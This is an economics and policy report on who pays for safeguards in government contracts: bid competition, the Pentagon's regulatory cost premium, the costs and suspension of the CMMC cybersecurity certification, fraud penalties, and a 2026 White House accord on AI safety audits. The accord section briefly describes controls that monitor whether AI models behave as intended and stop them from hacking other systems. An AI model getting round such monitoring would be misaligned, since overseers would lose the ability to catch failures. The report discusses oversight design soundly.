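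The research closest to AI purchasing concerns federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications. About 45 percent of these contracts attracted only one bid, according to Karam Kang in Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Almost Half of Government Contracts Have No Competition?*. Even when any firm could compete, the median was two bids, Kang told Federal News Network in *Researchers at CMU say federal procurement could be more competitive*. Reserving contracts for small firms seemed to increase competition among those firms.

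In *Winning by Default*, Kang and Miller modelled an official who searches for sellers, at some cost, and then negotiates with them. They found that an additional seller was worth much less than a simple auction would imply. This was because the official could already bargain away part of the advantage a seller has from knowing its own costs, and because sellers were fairly similar once the model accounted for project type. Losing one bidder because of an AI clause might therefore raise the price only slightly.

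In Kentucky paving, by contrast, Duncan and colleagues found that an additional bidder had a very large effect on the price. Competition there was very low compared with other states, and they concluded that increasing it would save the state more than repealing the wage law would. A road agency collects sealed bids and takes the lowest, while a federal technology buyer can negotiate, which may explain some of the difference. An official who buys a commercial AI tool can also negotiate, but usually without seeing the supplier's costs, and can't threaten to go elsewhere if every other seller has left. The findings from technology contracts are therefore more relevant to the loss of a fourth bidder than to the loss of the second.

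### The price of expected changes

Contractors also charge for changes they expect the government to make later. In California's road auctions, engineers list each item of work with an estimated quantity, and every bidder states a price per unit. The state uses the estimated quantities to find the lowest total bid, but it pays for the quantities the contractor actually uses, plus any changes the two sides negotiate.

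A bidder that could foresee errors in the estimates could exploit them. Collin's *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions* works through one contract from the state's data for 1999 to 2005. One bidder could have raised its payment by 56 percent, without changing its total bid, by putting its entire price on the single item that was going to exceed its estimate and offering everything else for nothing. In practice, bidders raised an item's price by only about 0.05 percent for every 1 percent by which it exceeded its estimate. The state can reject bids that look irregular.

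Bidders protected themselves by raising their bids overall. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated that adaptation costs made up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid on paving contracts. These are the costs of disrupted work and of negotiating changes, not counting the cost of the additional work itself. On a $9 million bid, that is $675,000 to $1.26 million. Adaptation costs were much larger than the margins bidders earned from market power or from private knowledge of their own costs.

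Adaptation costs closely resemble the complexity costs of AI safeguards. A bidder that expects the agency to order a new filter halfway through a contract can include the cost of the disruption in its bid. Taxpayers then pay that cost even if the agency never orders the filter.

The percentages probably don't transfer to software. A paving crew with idle machines loses money differently from a team that has to repeat its tests. Bajari and colleagues also inferred the costs from bids with a model, since contractors don't report them. But the mechanism requires only a vague contract and bidders that expect changes, so AI suppliers may well add a margin for the same reason.

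### The Pentagon's 18 percent

The best-known estimate of what procurement rules cost is in *The Department of Defense (DoD) Regulatory Cost Premium* (1994), which put the average premium at 18 percent. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand produced the study with the consultancy TASC at the request of William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, who wanted evidence to support reform.

The research institute RAND described the method in *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on DoD Acquisition* (2006). The consultants visited ten contractor sites with $7.2 billion in military sales and interviewed about 1,000 people. They divided each department's work into activities, about 5,000 in all, and asked managers how much each would cost if the best commercial practice replaced the Pentagon's rules and oversight. To calculate the premium, they added up the estimated savings and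 divided the total by the site's value-added costs, which are its total costs minus purchased materials and subcontracts.

The 18 percent premium applies to a contractor's value-added costs, which exclude payments to suppliers. If a contractor spends $100 million, of which $40 million goes to suppliers, its value-added costs are $60 million. An 18 percent premium on those costs is $10.8 million, or 10.8 percent of its total spending. The suppliers may have compliance costs of their own, but the prime contractor's figure doesn't include them. The study also measured costs inside the firm. Many people read the result as an 18 percent increase in the price the Pentagon paid, which assumes that the contractors recovered everything.

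Ten of the more than 120 rules accounted for nearly half of the premium. A military quality-assurance standard was the most expensive, at 1.7 percent of value-added costs, followed by the law on certified cost data at 1.3 percent. Several others concerned accounting, progress reports and dealings with auditors. Much of the premium therefore paid for what would be called verification in AI contracts, not for better equipment.

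Other estimates from the time were similar. In GAO's *Cost of Products Sold to DOD* (1994), twelve companies estimated their additional costs from federal procurement rules and specifications at 19 percent on average. All these figures relied on the judgement of people who worked for contractors and would have benefited from lighter rules. RAND called the Coopers & Lybrand numbers "semi-quantitative estimates" and pointed out that the consultants had not counted the benefits of oversight or the cost of reform.

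When the Pentagon tried to collect the savings, most of them disappeared.

| What the figure covers | Percentage of value-added costs |
|---|---|
| All rules, according to Coopers & Lybrand | 18 |
| The 24 most expensive rules, according to Coopers & Lybrand | 13.4 |
| Savings on those 24 rules that a Pentagon working group thought possible | 6.3 |
| Savings that ten contractors in a Pentagon pilot scheme had targeted by December 1995 | about 1.2 |

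The last line comes from GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1996). The ten contractors had value-added costs of about $9.6 billion and expected to save $119 million. GAO explained that some of the rules made good business sense and that the firms would have imposed similar requirements on themselves. Managers had estimated what it cost to follow a rule, including costs that would remain if the rule went away.

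The Pentagon objected that these results came from work in progress, and that one participant was aiming for 5 percent. GAO replied that citing only one of the ten sites would be misleading, and that four of them were no longer actively looking for further savings. A year later, GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1997) reported little success with nine of the ten most expensive rules. This was partly because some rules came from Congress or other agencies, the Pentagon and its contractors disagreed about which oversight was useful, and a change at one factory often needed the consent of several military customers. The small savings therefore don't prove that the remaining rules were worth their cost.

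Removing a rule can also be expensive. The Pentagon expected that, in the near term, most contractors would spend at least as much on switching to common processes as they would save. By 1998, it had made more than 1,000 such changes at more than 300 sites. RAND put the direct savings at $30.3 million, or less than 0.05 percent of the research and development budget. A later panel of the House Armed Services Committee cited the 18 percent figure again and thought the costs had probably grown, according to the Lexington Institute's *HASC Panel Report Highlights Hidden Costs In Defense Acquisition System*.

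An industry survey on the cost of AI clauses could contain the same errors. If managers report everything they spend on access controls, testing and incident response, they will include work that hospitals and banks also demand. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking managers what their firm would stop doing if the clause were removed, then checking some of the answers against firms with no government customers.

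### Why AI contracts are harder to study

A road contractor pays wages for every mile it builds, but a software contractor can copy a safeguard almost for free. The effect of an AI clause on the price therefore depends on how many customers share the development cost, and percentages from construction can't be used to estimate it. Recurring costs, such as running a second model to check every document, are closer to wages.

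Copying also undermines the kind of comparison the Kentucky study relied on, in which state and federal roads were separate projects with separate bids. If the 200-person company builds a recording system for the Department of Veterans Affairs and includes it in the version it sells to hospitals, both prices may rise together. A researcher who uses the hospitals as a comparison group would see no difference and might conclude that the clause cost nothing.

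Road agencies also know roughly what a job should cost. Kentucky's engineers prepare a confidential estimate before they open the bids, so the researchers could tell whether a bid was high for that project. An agency that buys an AI tool rarely has such an estimate. Two document tools can differ in accuracy, speed and support, and their prices can change within months for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

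The number of bidders is also less informative for AI contracts than for road contracts. Krasnokutskaya and Seim found that work by subcontractors shared among rival road builders made up at most 5 percent of a bid. But five firms that offer document tools might all rent their model from one AI developer. If a contract clause raises that developer's charges, all five firms have the same increase to recover, and competition among them gives the agency little protection from it.

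Nobody can yet estimate the effect of GSA's clause as economists did for the wage laws. The clause has been mandatory only since October 2026, while Duncan and colleagues used three years of bids from before the repeal and almost four from after it. Researchers might be able to compare language-model products with software on the same GSA schedule that the clause does not cover. They would have to record prices, bidders and failures for both groups from now on. They would also have to watch for sellers that redesign or relabel a product to escape the clause, much as a developer in Los Angeles could stop at 64 homes.

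## The US defence cybersecurity certification: costs placed on contractors, then suspended

The closest precedent for GSA's AI clause is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US defence department's scheme for checking its contractors' cybersecurity. The department planned to make many contractors pay for outside assessments of safeguards they had already promised to have. It suspended that plan in July 2026, four months before the assessments were due to become a general requirement.

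### Security duties on the contractor's own word

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, which the government calls controlled unclassified information, or CUI. Since 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow a standard from NIST, the US standards agency. The standard has 110 requirements, including staff training, two-factor logins and monitoring for risks. Firms that hold only "federal contract information", meaning ordinary non-public information about a contract, must take 15 basic measures.

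For eight years the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance with cybersecurity requirements, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The defence department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies did not apply the requirements consistently. In 2022, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

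The Department of Defense set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, after Congress told it to develop a common framework. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recorded contractors' complaints that the first version was complex and that outside assessments would be expensive. Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the department's about 200,000 suppliers. The department announced a simpler version in 2021 and issued the final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), in October 2024. The rule's stated purpose was to verify security measures that contractors already had to have, and only the top certification level added new ones.

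| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The firm or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for the most critical programmes | 134 | The defence department, every three years |

At every level, the firm must affirm each year that it still complies. A separate contract rule began adding these levels to solicitations on 10 November 2025, at first mainly with self-assessments. Outside assessments were to follow in November 2026 and Level 3 reviews a year later, and the scheme was to cover all relevant contracts from November 2028. The rule exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, so it mainly affects firms that provide goods or services made specifically for the military.

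### What each cost figure includes

Published estimates of what CMMC costs are hard to compare because they measure different things. The largest covers the whole rule. GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024) reported that the department put the annualised cost at $4.00 billion using a 7 percent discount rate and $4.23 billion using a 3 percent rate. An annualised cost is the constant yearly amount with the same present value as a series of uneven costs. The lower rate gives the higher figure because the scheme was to grow over several years, and a lower rate discounts those later costs less.

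The department expected the rule to affect 229,818 small firms from its fourth year, according to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*. If these firms bore the entire $4.0 billion, they would pay an average of about $17,400 each a year. Larger firms pay part of the total, so the true average for small firms must be lower. The average is low because the department expected most small firms to need only Level 1.

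A small firm that needs an outside assessment pays much more. The department estimated about $102,000 for the first assessment and affirmation, including the firm's own preparation. According to Petronella Technology, which sells cybersecurity services, the estimate includes $31,234 for three assessors working a total of 120 hours at $260.28 an hour. Petronella gave $104,670 as the cost of the full three-year cycle, and the extra amount of almost $3,000 presumably covers the two later affirmations.

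The remaining $70,000 or so covers the firm's own time spent preparing, documenting and taking part. Halving the assessor's fee would therefore reduce the total by only about 15 percent. Clearer rules on what evidence a firm needs could save more.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, gave the highest estimate for a single firm. It said total compliance costs "can reach" $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

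| Figure | Whose estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $4.0 billion a year | Defence department | The whole rule, at a 7 percent discount rate |
| $102,000 | Defence department | A small firm's first outside assessment and affirmation |
| $105,000 | Defence department | The same, plus affirmations in the next two years |
| $31,000 | Defence department | The part of that cost paid to the assessor |
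| $593,800 | SBA | The most a small firm might pay in total |

Every firm at Level 2 has to meet the same 110 requirements, so the SBA's totals for firms with an outside assessment and firms that assess themselves should differ only by the extra cost of the outside assessment. They differ by $205,200. The department's estimates, as quoted by the contractor SSE (2026), are $101,752 for an outside assessment and $34,277 for a self-assessment, a difference of only $67,475. The SBA may have expected assessors to charge far more, or assumed that firms needing an outside assessment have more complicated systems, but its announcement gave no breakdown.

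The SBA's higher figure, $593,800, can't be an average either. The agency said the next phase would have required more than 120,000 small businesses to seek compliance. If each paid that much, the total would be $71 billion. Spread over three years, that is about six times the department's estimate for the whole rule.

### The dispute over the baseline

The department left out the cost of the safeguards because contractors with CUI had been required to have them since 2017. Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026) defended this approach, arguing that firms were already expected to build secure systems and that CMMC added only the assessment. Critics count everything a firm has to spend before it can pass, which can include a separate network for sensitive files, encryption, new login tools, monitoring and security staff. CSIS noted that such work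 can cost more than the assessment.

Which of them is right depends on the firm.

| Firm | Did it already owe the 110 requirements? | What it has to spend because of CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that already complies | Yes | The cost of the assessment |
| Supplier that promised to comply but didn't | Yes | The assessment and the missing safeguards |
| Subcontractor without CUI whose customer demands Level 2 | No | The assessment and the safeguards |
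| Newcomer to defence work that will handle CUI | No | The assessment and the safeguards |

The department's estimate covers the right items for a supplier that already complies. The critics are right about a subcontractor without CUI, because it didn't have to have these safeguards until its customer asked for a certificate. A newcomer would have been required to have them under its first contract even without CMMC, but before CMMC it could promise them and install them later or not at all.

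The difficult case is a supplier that agreed to provide safeguards and didn't. It has no good claim to be paid for them now, and its contract price may already have covered them. But it may instead have won the contract because it left their cost out of its bid. If a safeguard costs $200,000, a firm that skips it can underbid an honest rival whose other costs are $100,000 lower. The government then pays less but gets an insecure supplier. Once somebody checks compliance, bids have to rise to cover safeguards that earlier prices left out, so enforcement costs the public money even though the law hasn't changed.

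The department justified the scheme with audits that pointed to widespread violations, yet its estimate of $4 billion a year assumed that all contractors already complied. Certification would improve security only if some contractors did not comply, and the cost would then exceed $4 billion because those firms would have to buy the safeguards they lacked. Critics make the opposite mistake when they count the safeguards as a cost of CMMC but ignore the data thefts that those safeguards would prevent.

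Agencies that write AI requirements into contracts now and start auditing compliance in a few years can expect the same argument. They could avoid some of it by asking bidders at the start to price the safeguards separately from the work of proving compliance.

### Why new entrants and fixed-price firms were most exposed

While the department was writing the rule, industry commenters asked it to state that it would reimburse the cost of repeat assessments and certificates. The department declined, so the costs a firm could recover depended on its contracts.

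The firm in the earlier overhead example did 40 percent of its work under cost-reimbursement contracts. If it put a $102,000 assessment into its overhead and the cost was allowable, it could bill the government for about $41,000 without winning a new contract. A firm with only fixed-price contracts could bill none of the cost until it next bid, and a newcomer has no defence contract to charge. A promise of reimbursement would have given the first firm more certainty. To help the other two, the department would have had to pay for certificates separately from contracts.

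A newcomer that wins a three-year contract worth $1 million a year spends 3.4 percent of the revenue on the assessment. If it also has to build the safeguards and its costs reach the SBA's upper figure, it spends almost 20 percent. It has to spend at least part of this money before it knows whether it will win. A certified incumbent has already spent the money and can use the same certificate in every competition for three years.

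The Department of Defense's contract rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), requires firms to have the required cybersecurity status when the department awards the contract. The department refused one commenter's request to give new bidders more time. However, it allows a firm at Level 2 or 3 to win a contract with a conditional status and close its remaining gaps within 180 days, which helps newcomers that are nearly ready. CSIS proposed government loans for the upfront cost, and several states already offer grants.

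### Prime contractors that demand more than the work needs

Under the contract rule, the government programme office sets the certification level for the prime contractor, which then sets the levels for its subcontractors. Each level is supposed to match the information the firm will handle. A subcontractor that keeps no government information on its own systems needs no assessment.

Prime contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work didn't involve CUI. CSIS said this was because the prime contractors were unsure whether they might need to share such information later, and compared the demand to an insurance policy. JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here* reported that several prime contractors were asking for compliance well ahead of the official schedule. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery expected that market pressure might lead firms to get outside assessments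 that their own contracts did not require.

A prime contractor has an incentive to require a higher certification level than a subcontractor needs. The subcontractor is the first to pay for the excess, whereas the prime contractor may face an investigation and lose business if it sets the level too low and the subcontractor leaks a weapon design. The prime contractor also can't look up a subcontractor's status in the department's database, so it depends on what the subcontractor chooses to share, and a certificate from an outside assessor is the easiest thing to ask for.

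The subcontractor's list of requirements grows from 15 to 110. Its cost of proving compliance rises from about $6,000 a year for a Level 1 self-assessment to about $35,000 a year for an outside assessment, not including any safeguards it has to buy. If several customers compete for its parts, it can raise its prices, and the prime contractor will bear the cost of its own caution. A machine shop that sells mostly to one aircraft maker has little chance of passing the cost on.

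Some of the excess cost came from the government. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that inconsistent marking of CUI was one of the main complaints during the review. An official who marks a harmless document as CUI can bring a supplier's whole network into the assessment. Training was also far behind. GAO found that 267 members of the department's purchasing workforce had finished the introductory online course on CMMC by September 2025, while the programme office hoped for about 113,000 within a year of the scheme's start.

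The same thing could happen with the GSA clause if cautious prime contractors demand signed attestations from all their software suppliers, including those that never handle government data.

### Too few assessors

By December 2025, the department's accreditation partner had authorised 92 assessment organisations, and another 28 were going through approval. There were 633 certified assessors. The SBA's complaint that the system had "only about 100 approved assessors" seems to refer to the organisations, each of which can employ many assessors.

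By a rough calculation, the shortage of assessors would probably have become serious in the third year. In teams of three, 633 assessors make 211 teams, and each team member spends about a working week on a small firm. BDO's figures show 5,565 small firms affected in the second year, which would be 26 assessments per team, or one every two weeks. In the third year there would be 18,554 firms, or 88 per team, more than the teams could do. These are upper limits for small firms, since many would only need to assess themselves, but larger firms would also want assessments, and theirs would take longer. Prime contractors would also have brought demand forward.

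A shortage of assessors makes firms wait longer and lets assessors charge more. A supplier that will lose a contract without a certificate will pay well above $31,000 to move up the queue, and the assessor keeps the difference as profit. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors, partly to bring fees down.

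GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not worked out and documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessment capacity. Officials told GAO that capacity was outside their control and that they could waive assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the cause of the shortage and, if used often, could defeat the purpose of verifying compliance. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks.

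GAO also pointed out that CMMC still used the previous revision of its NIST standard, although NIST had published a new one in May 2024. The bodies that train assessors said they might need up to a year to update courses and exams once new rules were final. A certificate for AI systems would go out of date more often, because a supplier may replace its model several times during the three years that a CMMC certificate lasts.

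### The suspension, and the firms said to be leaving

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the outside assessments planned for November and all later stages. It also began removing the requirement from contracts that already had it. According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, contracting officers were to amend existing contracts at the next modification or before the next option period. (The Trump administration calls the defence department the Department of War.)

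Contractors still had the same security duties after the suspension. The Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the programme as "paused in Phase 1", with self-assessments and selected government-led assessments against the same 110 requirements. A firm that falsely affirms its compliance can still be sued under the False Claims Act.

The suspension therefore removed much less of the cost than the announcements implied. By the department's estimates, a small firm that assesses itself instead of hiring an assessor saves about $67,000 every three years. By the SBA's estimates, it saves up to $205,200 but still has to pay up to $388,600. It can avoid paying the remainder only by leaving out safeguards the law requires, in which case the government and the people whose data it holds bear the risk.

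The suspension hurt firms that had prepared early. A supplier that paid for a certificate in the spring of 2026 now competes with rivals that waited and paid nothing. The certificate may still impress a prime contractor, but the supplier can no longer count on prime contractors to exclude uncertified rivals. Assessment organisations had also invested in staff and in passing their own Level 2 assessments to serve customers who may not come. If the department brings outside assessments back, both groups have reason to wait until the last moment to prepare.

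Officials justified the suspension mainly by CMMC's effect on small firms. The SBA said that the pressures of CMMC had "caused many firms to leave or consider leaving" defence work, but did not say how many had left or how many were considering it. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the scheme's bureaucratic requirements drove small businesses away and cited SBA reports as part of her evidence. Her statement is therefore not independent of the SBA's.

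SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) referred to a forecast from government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out. GAO had listed a risk to plan for, that small firms "may decide not to participate". The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, believed that the department had underestimated costs, but in March 2026 it was still asking firms what certification had cost them.

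None of these sources measured how many firms left. A researcher could estimate this by comparing the number of small firms that bid for contracts with and without CUI, before and after November 2025. The result would be hard to interpret, because some firms may have left in anticipation of a requirement that never took effect, and others for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. It would also matter which firms left, since the department may be better off without suppliers that can't protect weapon designs.

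### The case for outside checks

The best argument for outside assessments is that the department had already tried trusting contractors' own reports, and all ten contractors in the 2022 review were in violation. If only half of such contractors were failing and the inspector general had picked ten at random, the chance of all ten failing would have been about one in a thousand. Inspectors don't usually pick at random, and a firm that misses one of 110 requirements is in violation even if the gap is minor. The review therefore isn't a reliable measure of the violation rate across the industry, but it is strong evidence against relying on contractors' reports alone.

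Contractors also have a financial reason to overstate their security, because the military bears most of the loss from a stolen design. CSIS pointed out that a supplier's small size does not reduce the damage, and that one company with weak security can expose others in its supply chain.

Spot checks with heavy penalties could in theory replace routine assessments. Suppose a firm can save $300,000 by leaving out safeguards and the government checks 5 percent of firms. Owners who care only about money will comply only if being caught costs them more than $6 million. Triple damages under the False Claims Act could reach that amount for a large contractor. A small company would go bankrupt long before paying $6 million, so the threat is weaker for the firms the suspension was meant to help. The government would have to check them more often, at taxpayers' expense.

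Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was not the time to loosen the standard. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, had studied the draft rules and found that the programme was in the department's best long-term interests, though it also noted the impact on the defence industry. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so depends on the scheme, defended its market-based approach but supported reducing duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

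The main argument against the old design came from Davies, who said that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment checks a firm at one point in time while threats keep changing. She also said that CMMC did nothing to protect the machinery on production lines, which attackers could shut down without stealing any data. Both criticisms are fair, but the interim arrangement shares the first weakness and lacks an independent check, because a Level 2 firm only has to assess itself once every three years.

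### The review and what came out of it

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* listed the task force's aims, which included lower barriers for small firms and alternatives to third-party assessment. It first met on 16 July, and the department asked industry for comments by mid-August.

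The department received more than 1,100 responses, with over 10,000 pages of documentation. Harper reported that, according to Davies, more than half supported the pause and some level of reform. This isn't surprising, since many respondents were firms that would have had to pay, and the department had asked respondents for the five "most prohibitive" costs or burdens they had experienced or expected. It also asked which security requirements meaningfully reduced risk, and those answers may be more useful because they could identify requirements that cost a lot and protect little.

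In September, Davies said the department wanted to move from periodic assessments to continuous ones that keep up with threats. On 27 October, two weeks before outside assessments were originally due to begin, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-running problems.

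With continuous checks, a supplier that now faces a large bill every three years would instead pay for monitoring every month. Monthly payments are easier to finance and to include in a price, though the total might be higher. If the government did the monitoring itself, taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The National Security Agency already offers defence contractors free services that look for weaknesses in their networks and block malicious sites. About 1,600 participants used them in August 2025, or less than 1 percent of the department's suppliers.

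## When shareholders pay

If a supplier bought a CMMC certificate shortly before the suspension and can't recover the cost, its owners bear the loss. Owners also pay for penalties the government won't reimburse, damages for false statements, and at least part of the safeguards a company adopts voluntarily. Outside procurement, utility regulators sometimes order shareholders to fund safety work, and those decisions provide an unusually clear record of how much owners paid and for what.

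### Losses on a price already agreed

Suppose the 200-person company has a three-year contract for its document tool at $1 million a year and expects a profit of $80,000 a year. If the safeguards cost $100,000 a year more than it planned, it loses $20,000 a year until the contract ends. If it stopped work early, the department could terminate the contract for cause, buy a replacement and claim the extra cost from the company.

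A firm cannot shift the loss to another contract that reimburses its costs, because a loss on one contract is not an allowable cost on another under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

Such losses can be large. In 2011, Boeing agreed to develop a refuelling aircraft for the US Air Force under a contract that capped the government's payment for development at $4.9 billion. By 2024 it had recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the programme, which its shareholders bore. The losses came from engineering and production problems, not a new safety clause, but a contractor that underestimates the cost of its safeguards is in the same position.

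In 2023, Boeing's finance chief said the company had not signed any new fixed-price development contracts and did not intend to. Shareholders paid for the old contract, but the government may have to offer better terms on the next one or do without a bidder.

### Fines and false statements

The FAR makes fines for breaking the law unallowable unless the contractor broke the law by following the contract or the contracting officer's written instructions. Suppose the firm in the earlier overhead example, which did 40 percent of its work under cost-reimbursement contracts, pays a $100,000 fine for a data leak. If it puts the fine into its overhead, it wrongly bills the government for $40,000. It has to repay that sum, and on larger contracts it can also owe a penalty of the same amount plus interest.

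Fines also get worse tax treatment than safeguards. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, $1 million spent on safeguards costs a profitable firm's owners $790,000, because the spending reduces the firm's taxable profit. Fines generally aren't deductible, so a $1 million fine costs them the full $1 million.

False statements about a safeguard can cost a firm much more than the safeguard itself. The False Claims Act imposes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim of between $14,308 and $28,619, the range the Justice Department set in 2025. The government doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to defraud anyone, but it must show more than an honest mistake, such as reckless disregard for the truth.

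If the document company falsely states that it tests its model and then sends 36 monthly invoices, the penalties alone come to between $515,000 and $1.03 million. If a court also finds that the government lost $300,000, triple damages add $900,000. The total could be well over half of the contract's $3 million value.

In March 2025, the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts. In 2021, the company had reported a score of 104 for compliance with the NIST security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of the settlement.

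Firms usually settle such cases for less than triple damages. But the government's standard settlement terms bar them from charging the government for their legal defence or for corrective work done in response to the investigation. A contractor that adds safeguards only after an investigation begins may therefore have to pay for them itself, even if it could have charged part of the cost to the government earlier.

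The owners who pay for a violation aren't always the ones who gained from it. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged cybersecurity failures between 2015 and 2021. Nightwing bought the business in 2024, after the alleged failures. A buyer can protect itself by making the seller responsible for earlier violations, but only if it considers the risk before the sale.

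### Safeguards that companies promise voluntarily

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which SpaceX now takes part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control:

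1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

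The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the team and "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce a plan for their technical controls by then and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by that date too. But the audits themselves have no deadline, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could hire an auditor in December and have no findings a year later.

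Under the accord quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". None of the accord's four commitments mentions cost or public money. Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably pays the fee, which reduces its profit unless it can raise its prices.

That will be hard at first, because a safety team and an audit are fixed costs. Some rivals, such as Microsoft and Amazon, don't have these costs because they did not sign.

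The direct cost is probably small for companies of this size. If, for illustration, the team and the auditor cost $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recently reported pace of $17 billion a quarter. Delay could cost far more. If an auditor finds that a control doesn't work and the company postpones a model for two months, it loses two months of sales from that model and may lose customers to a competitor.

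A company that pays for its own audit has a reason to choose a lenient auditor, and if it also decides the audit's scope, it has a lot of control over both the cost and the result. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted that the accord leaves open what qualifies an assessor and what makes one independent. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She described an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment and reports favourably on controls it helped design. The gap she identified is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and stricter rules on who may do them could bring it business.

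Desai also worried that expensive audits would exclude smaller developers. One new service, from the US accountants' association and the certification company AIUC, includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which could be a serious expense for a company with ten developers.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president's list of agencies that would deal with misuse omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Shareholders therefore bear the cost only as long as managers choose to spend the money. If profits fall, managers can cut a voluntary audit more easily than one a contract requires.

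A voluntary promise can still have legal force. If a developer falsely tells an agency that outside auditors have checked its controls, and the agency relies on this when deciding to pay, the developer could face a claim under the False Claims Act. Misleading statements to investors can also lead to lawsuits.

Companies also face claims for harm regardless of what they promised. Duball reported a class action against OpenAI after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier. If the plaintiffs win, OpenAI's owners will pay for some of the harm, less whatever insurance covers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the costs of developers' unsafe decisions currently fall on "the American people", and called for strong legal liability and regulation.

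### What investors can see

Investors can't easily tell how much of their money a company spends on safety. US accounting rules don't require a separate figure, and most of the spending ends up in research and development, which companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia report as a single total. New rules for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026 will make listed companies break down their main expenses into categories such as staff pay and depreciation. These categories won't show what the spending was for, so safety researchers' salaries will still be grouped with those of other engineers.

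Meta has shown that a company can put a figure on its safety spending if it wants to. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in January 2024 that it had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016. But that figure mostly covered harmful content and abuse on its social networks, and outsiders couldn't check which costs Meta had included.

Companies disclose more about what might go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus, according to a Reuters report that Duball summarised, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of greater potential for harm as its models act more independently. Investors can use these warnings to judge whether the shares are risky. They would need spending figures, and preferably the auditors' findings, to judge whether the company is doing enough to reduce the risks.

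### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

Anthropic's owners face a different kind of loss because the company kept its own limits on how customers may use its models. In July 2025, the defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

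Here the supplier wanted to keep a safeguard that the government wanted removed. In most of the cases so far, the government asks for the safeguard and the supplier tries to recover its cost. The limits cost little to maintain, but they put revenue at risk, first from the department and then, after it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, from other agencies and private customers. The company estimated that it could lose up to "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue for 2026, which is at least ten times the maximum value of the original contract.

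The designation stands for now because the appeals panel upheld it in September 2026. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Unless that court or the Supreme Court overturns the decision, Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost of any sales lost because of the designation.

Shareholders probably won't bear the whole loss. If agencies switch to a model that suits them less well, taxpayers lose too. People who buy shares after reading about the dispute in the prospectus can pay less for them. The loss therefore falls mainly on those who owned shares when the dispute began, including the company's staff.

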